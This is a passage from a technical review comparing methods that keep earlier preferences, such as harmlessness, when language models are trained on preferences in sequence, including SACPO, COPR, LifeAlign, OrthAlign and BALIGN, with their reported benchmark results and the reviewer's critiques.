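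Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO on Alpaca-7B with more than 30,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained in two rounds, usually for helpfulness first and then safety, and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of the SFT model. They measured helpfulness on 129 benign questions from AlpacaEval and safety on 83 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The Safe RLHF study had used the provocative prompts to measure both, which made some safe models look more helpful than human readers thought they were.

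The safety round greatly improved harmlessness and slightly lowered helpfulness. Wachi and colleagues also scored the model after its first round, which allowed them to measure forgetting directly. But with 129 questions, a win rate has a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points, so the test could miss a moderate loss.

Wachi and colleagues also tried a different algorithm in each round. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, not from pairs. KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety worked well, but DPO for helpfulness followed by KTO for safety did much worse than DPO in both rounds. They guess that KTO suits safety training poorly.

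Their test of training order is hard to interpret because the two models it compares also weight helpfulness differently. In the ideal case, a round with setting b adds the reward divided by b to the exponent. With helpfulness first, they used 0.1 for helpfulness, so a second-round value of 0.01 gives a total of 10r + 100g, where r is the helpfulness reward and g the safety score. With safety first, they used 0.01 for safety, so the same second-round value gives 100r + 100g, with ten times as much weight on helpfulness. The theory therefore predicts at least part of the large gap they found at this setting, which they could not fully explain. The proper comparison for the first model is a safety-first run with a second-round value of 0.1.

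### Averaging the models before and after a round

If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights after the two rounds, the averaged model in P-SACPO is

θ = θ₁ + q(θ₂ − θ₁)

The share q sets how much of the second round's change is kept, and the first round's change is kept in full. Averaging a helpfulness model and a safety model, each trained separately starting from the SFT model, shrinks the changes from both. This may explain why P-SACPO gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than such averaging, with a second-round β of 0.01 and q at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

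Wachi and colleagues compared only the answers generated by these three mixtures. Scoring old pairs on the mixtures would be a version of the straight-line test for the cause of forgetting.

Averaging separately trained models gives inconsistent results. In the SPO experiments, the harmless model seemed to dominate the merged model. In Lin and colleagues' trial with Llama 3 and UltraFeedback, a plain average gave harmless responses to only 56.32% of harmful requests, compared with 90.38% after harmlessness training alone. KnOTS, which brings the LoRA changes into a common space before merging them, reached 85.50%, but its helpfulness win rate was 59.70%, compared with 77.23% after helpfulness training alone. One unsuccessful mixture is weak evidence against merging in general, because the balance between preferences depends on both the merging method and each model's share.

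### Stored responses and an explicit limit

A second round can also include data from the first. *COPR* (2024) argues that replaying old pairs with DPO causes overfitting, because repeated passes keep widening the gaps on the same stored pairs with no limit. It proposes Continual Optimal Policy Regularization (COPR), which gives each pair a finite target instead.

For a prompt with J ranked responses, COPR gives the response in position j, counting from the worst, the score

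A_j = (2j − J − 1)/J

It then calculates a target distribution over those responses proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(A_j/β), where π_ref is the model at the start of that task's round. The two responses in a pair have scores of −½ and ½, so the target moves the gap between their log-probabilities by 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1. IPO has a similar finite target, which would be 5 at the same β.

When the model learns a later task, COPR keeps a sample of the prompts and responses from earlier tasks. For each earlier task, it measures the KL divergence between the model's current distribution over the stored responses and that task's target distribution. COPR limits the average divergence to its value at the start of the round, so that new training does not move the model further from the old target. A multiplier for each old task enforces this limit, as λ does in Safe RLHF.

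This is close to the adjustable α that Lou and colleagues proposed for SPO but did not use in their main experiments. COPR can calculate the divergence without generating text, which avoids much of the noise that made Wachi and colleagues reject adjustable multipliers. But the limit covers only relative probabilities among stored responses, so all of them could become less probable together, as in likelihood displacement. To counter this, COPR adds a supervised term for the best response.

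The trial used three tasks in sequence: dialogue from HH-RLHF, summaries of Reddit posts and text from IMDB film reviews. *COPR* reports better results than other continual-learning methods on reward scores, GPT-4 judgments and human assessments, and says these results were consistent across different task orders and amounts of stored data. Because the tasks use different kinds of prompts, the trial mainly tests whether a model forgets one task while learning another. It does not test what happens when two preferences rank the same responses in opposite orders.

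### Replay and memory consolidation in LifeAlign

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines replay with changes to both the loss and the weights. The method first shuffles stored pairs from earlier tasks together with the new pairs. After each task, it adds a random 20% of that task's pairs to a fixed-size store and removes the oldest pairs if the store is full.

The loss gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. With m as the difference in implicit reward between the two responses, it is

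L = −(1 − σ(m))² log σ(m)

The first factor is what this loss adds to DPO. At m = 2, where the model already clearly favors the preferred response, the gradient is 4% as large as in DPO. At m = −2, it is 22% larger than in DPO. A new pair usually starts near m = 0, where the gradient is 60% as large, although Li and colleagues describe the loss as nearly identical to DPO for new pairs.

This change alone can preserve an earlier preference. On the conflict pair with φ₁ = −20 and β = 0.1, the pair's weight falls to 0.05 when φ₂ is about 10, whereas in DPO φ₂ has to reach 29.4. If training instead runs for as many steps as DPO needs to reach φ₂ = 29.4, φ₂ reaches about 14. In both cases, the model keeps the first preference because it learns less of the new one.

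Li and colleagues then process the LoRA weight changes from the new task before adding them to the model:

1. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions of change, and keep the fewest directions that hold at least 90% of the squared size. This is meant to remove noise.
2. They treat the remaining change as one long vector and split it into a part that lies in the space spanned by earlier tasks' changes and a part at right angles to that space.
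3. They halve the first part, keep the second part unchanged and add both to the model's weights. The result also joins the record of earlier changes.

They call the overlapping part a conflict, but an update that strengthens an earlier preference also overlaps with that preference. When two objectives reinforce each other, as in UltraFeedback, halving the overlap would discard useful learning. Results were best when they halved the overlap rather than removing it completely, perhaps because some of it was helpful.

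#### The trial with six tasks

The main trial started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used six tasks: Capybara-Preferences for following instructions, HC3 for matching human answers, harmlessness and helpfulness from HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF, and TruthfulQA. If m_(i,j) is the score on task j after training on task i, the measure of retention is

backward transfer = average of (m_(6,j) − m_(j,j)) over the first five tasks

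This has the opposite sign to forgetting, so a negative value means a loss. Li and colleagues calculate it from ratings by the language model DeepSeek-V3 and from two measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The ratings are more relevant here because a good answer can use different words from the reference.

Backward transfer in the ratings was −9.21 for plain sequential training, −6.66 for ordinary replay and +1.31 for LifeAlign. Most of the improvement over replay came from processing the weight changes. With neither this processing nor the modified loss, backward transfer was −7.02. Processing alone raised it to −0.01, and the modified loss alone raised it to −4.47. The ablation did not test noise removal and the halving of overlaps separately, so noise removal may account for some of the effect of processing.

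LifeAlign's advantage over replay depended on the starting model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LifeAlign's average final rating was 60.84, compared with 57.31 for replay. With Mistral-7B, the ratings were 60.08 and 59.42, and both methods led to slight forgetting. On Qwen, LifeAlign still had a small positive backward transfer of 0.51 when the task order was reversed, while replay lost 3.41 points.

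These figures include any forgetting caused by supervised fine-tuning, not just by preference training. For every task, Li and colleagues ran three epochs of supervised fine-tuning and then three of DPO, with a learning rate 20 times as high in the supervised stage. Much of the loss under plain sequential training could therefore come from that stage. A sequence of DPO rounds alone might cause less forgetting, leaving less for LifeAlign to prevent.

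### Keeping updates away from earlier directions

Bhandari and colleagues measured almost no opposition between the gradients of two objectives, although their measurements were weak. If opposition is rare, methods that remove it should have little effect. Li and colleagues tested one such method, Gradient Episodic Memory, which corrects an update when it would increase the loss on stored examples. Its backward transfer was −10.47, slightly worse than that of plain training. O-LoRA, which penalizes overlap between new and old adapters, lost 18.28 points in the same trial, but its final average was higher than that of plain training because it had scored higher before the losses.

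OrthAlign, the method of Lin and colleagues, restricts the updates more directly. Let ΔW₁ be the first round's change to one of the model's weight matrices. Its singular value decomposition is

ΔW₁ = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term responds to one input direction vᵢ and adds to one output direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The terms with the largest strengths account for most of the first round's effect. OrthAlign selects k of the remaining output directions, collects them in a matrix Û, and projects the second round's update onto them:

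ΔW₂ = ÛÛᵀG

G is the update that training would make without the restriction. To choose k, the method raises the strengths of the last k directions to the average of the leading ones, which imitates a strong second round. It then checks how much this lowers a reward based on the probabilities of preferred responses in the safety data. By default, Lin and colleagues keep at least two thirds of the original reward. This check requires some first-round data, and they used 3,000 examples.

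#### What the projection guarantees

The projection ensures that the two rounds change different output directions, but it does not preserve the model's behaviour on old prompts. Suppose that, for one input, the first round adds (1, 0) to a layer's output and the second adds (0, 5). The changes are at right angles, but the total change is (1, 5), and later layers use both numbers. To keep the old output, ΔW₂x would have to be zero for every input x that the old prompts produce. That requires projecting on the input side, into the null space of those inputs.

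Lin and colleagues do prove a limit on changes to safety, but for a different subspace. They take the k directions in which a safety score curves most steeply and assume that its gradient lies entirely within them. For an update Δ at right angles to all k directions, and to second order, the score g then satisfies

g(θ + Δ) − g(θ) ≤ ½ λ_(k+1) ‖Δ‖²

Here λ_(k+1) is the largest curvature outside the chosen directions. Since a higher g means greater safety, the inequality limits how much safety can improve, not how much it can fall. The argument becomes useful if g is a safety loss instead, because the inequality then limits how much the loss can rise.

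Even in that form, the guarantee may not apply to the method. The singular vectors of ΔW₁ show the directions in which the first round changed the weights most, which may not be the directions to which safety is most sensitive. The gradient may also have a component outside the steepest directions. The curvature for safety can also change greatly during the later round, as Guo and colleagues found in supervised training.

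#### How much harmlessness and helpfulness remained

Measured retention of harmlessness was nevertheless high. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses in the same runs that compared DPO with SPO, where harmlessness was trained first.

| Model and later data | DPO, two rounds | OrthAlign, two rounds | DPO, three rounds | OrthAlign, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 66.53 | 88.07 | 52.69 | 87.30 |
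| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 71.24 | 93.84 | 51.92 | 91.34 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 50.96 | 80.60 | 27.11 | 78.00 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 45.07 | 90.30 | 39.23 | 88.12 |

After a round of helpfulness training on UltraFeedback, OrthAlign preserved 95% of the harmlessness that Llama 3 had gained in its first round, compared with 45% for plain DPO. After a truthfulness round, OrthAlign still preserved 93%.

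Retention was much lower when helpfulness came first. Helpfulness training alone gave Llama 3 a win rate of 77.23%, where 50% is the level of the SFT model. After harmlessness training with OrthAlign, the win rate fell to 61.87%, so the model kept only 44% of its gain. The average of the harmlessness and helpfulness scores does not show this loss, because it was similar in both orders, at 79.59 with harmlessness first and 77.27 with helpfulness first. Lin and colleagues describe the method as robust to training order on the basis of that average.

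Adding the projection to SPO raised its harmlessness on HelpSteer2 from 71.15% to 92.88%, slightly below the 93.84% for DPO with the projection. SPO's extra term therefore gave no additional protection for harmlessness in this test, though SPO with the projection scored slightly higher on helpfulness than DPO with the projection (67.28% compared with 65.71%).

The projection also raised helpfulness above the level of unrestricted DPO on HelpSteer2, which is surprising for a method that limits what the second round can change. Three epochs at a high learning rate may have damaged the unrestricted models, in which case any tighter restriction would have helped. In a test of different subspace sizes, harmlessness fell from 93.80% at rank 12 to 81.34% at rank 26, while helpfulness changed little from rank 14 onwards. The projection may protect harmlessness through its careful choice of directions,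 or simply by allowing fewer directions of any kind. Lin and colleagues report no run with a random subspace of the same size, which would help distinguish these explanations.

### Choosing which pairs to train on

The remaining approach changes the new dataset instead of the training method. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) scores each preference pair for its risk of damaging general abilities, but does not measure the loss of an earlier preference.

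Their method, BALIGN, combines three features of each preference pair. The first is how strongly the starting model already favors one response, measured by average log-probability per token. A large gap in either direction counts as risky, because the model either learns little from the pair or has to change a lot to fit it. The second is the difference in length between the responses, since a large difference can dominate the DPO margin regardless of their quality. The third is how closely the pair's vocabulary resembles that of general benchmark data. Kim and colleagues expect a closer resemblance to make the pair's gradients interfere more with general skills.

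They tested the features separately by dividing HH-RLHF into fifths according to each feature and training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. General ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction-following. For the first feature, it fell by 0.08 points after training on the lowest-risk fifth and by 3.48 after training on the highest-risk fifth. Length difference had a smaller effect, with losses of 0.38 and 2.19. Similar vocabulary did not increase the loss of general ability but reduced the gain in preference accuracy from 3.80 points to 1.67.

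In the main trial, Kim and colleagues selected 5% of the data and trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the harmlessness results for the same Llama model. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other response.

| Training data | Loss of general ability | Gain in preference accuracy |
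|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| 5% selected by BALIGN | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Almost all the protection came from training on less data. Random selection reduced the loss by 4.34 points, and BALIGN reduced it by only another 0.15. BALIGN's clearer advantage is that the model learned more of the new preference from the same number of pairs.

A developer could adapt the first feature to a second preference round by calculating it with π1. Pairs on which π1 strongly favors the newly rejected response would include many conflict pairs, so dropping them would probably protect the earlier preference. It would also remove the pairs that are most informative about how the two preferences differ. Kim and colleagues never trained on the two preferences in sequence, so their results don't show whether the protection would be worth the lost information.

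### Sequential against joint training

SACPO's theorem shows that, in the ideal case, two rounds of training reach the same optimum as joint training. Wachi and colleagues compared SACPO with Safe RLHF, which trains on helpfulness and safety together, and SACPO did better on both. SACPO had the same data conditions as the first version of the Safe RLHF model and less favorable conditions than the second and third. But the two methods also use different algorithms, since Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning and SACPO used DPO and KTO. The comparison therefore shows that a sequential method can beat one joint method, but it doesn't rule out some loss of performance from training in sequence.

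Lin and colleagues' results for MODPO, which combines the two objectives in one loss, have a similar limitation. With Llama 3 and UltraFeedback, MODPO reached 49.50% for harmlessness and 79.00% for helpfulness, while sequential DPO reached 66.53% and 72.29%. The models differ mainly in their balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, so neither approach is clearly better.

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test by training the same Qwen model both jointly and in sequence. The table lists the tasks in training order, with the final ratings on each. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks.

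| Task | Trained on this task only | Joint | Plain sequence | Replay | EWC | LifeAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara-Preferences | 52.69 | 52.88 | 34.74 | 49.84 | 48.01 | 50.63 |
| HC3 | 53.09 | 56.35 | 37.68 | 53.19 | 22.81 | 54.84 |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 45.78 | 50.19 | 50.23 | 47.88 | 61.81 | 54.38 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 55.06 | 54.01 | 34.57 | 31.83 | 47.65 | 46.54 |
| Safe-RLHF | 52.90 | 60.09 | 43.05 | 46.98 | 41.55 | 64.74 |
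| TruthfulQA | 69.52 | 68.55 | 66.87 | 64.94 | 55.06 | 73.37 |

The plain sequence averages 44.5 across these tasks, compared with 57.0 for joint training. (Li and colleagues report 39.72 for the plain sequence in their summary, which does not match its six separate scores.) LifeAlign averages 57.4, about the same as joint training, so on average it prevents the loss caused by training in sequence.

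No sequential method matched joint training on helpfulness. Joint training scored 54.01, while the best sequential method, EWC, scored 47.65. LifeAlign scored 46.54, and its average matches that of joint training only because it did better on harmlessness, Safe-RLHF and TruthfulQA. On HH-RLHF harmlessness, plain sequential training did no worse than joint training. The Safe-RLHF task came immediately after the helpfulness task, so safety training may have eroded helpfulness here, as it did in the tests of plain DPO. The supervised stage could also be responsible, and the table does not show how its effect compares with that of DPO.

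With joint training, a developer who receives six datasets one at a time and retrains from scratch on everything received so far after each arrival has to process 21 datasets' worth of data, compared with six when training on each dataset in sequence. Replay falls between the two, but the developer still has to keep some of the old data.

### The methods compared

The retention figures below come from different models, orders and scores, so they do not form a ranking.

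| Method | Mechanism | Data kept from earlier rounds | Extra cost | Measured retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACPO | Uses β in the second round to set the balance | None | A new second round for each setting | Slight loss of helpfulness after safety training |
| P-SACPO | Averages the models from before and after the second round | None, only the earlier model's weights | Averaging and testing each mixture | Better balance than averaging separately trained models; no retention figure |
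| COPR | Limits how far the model may move from earlier targets | A sample of prompts and ranked responses | Calculating the limits on stored data and adjusting the multipliers | Better than other continual-learning methods on three tasks, by its own report |
| LifeAlign | Replays old pairs, weakens the push on learned pairs and halves overlapping weight changes | A sample of pairs, plus earlier weight changes | Extra pairs in each round and matrix decompositions after it | Ratings on earlier tasks rose by 1.31 points on average; plain training lost 9.21 |
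| OrthAlign | Projects updates away from the first round's main output directions | A sample of preferred responses, plus earlier weight changes | Matrix decompositions and a search for the subspace size | 95% of the harmlessness gain after helpfulness training; 44% of the helpfulness gain in the reverse order |
| BALIGN | Trains on the 5% of new pairs with the lowest risk scores | None from earlier preferences; uses general benchmark data | At most one pass of the starting model over the dataset | Not tested on earlier preferences; general ability fell by 0.93 points instead of 5.42 |
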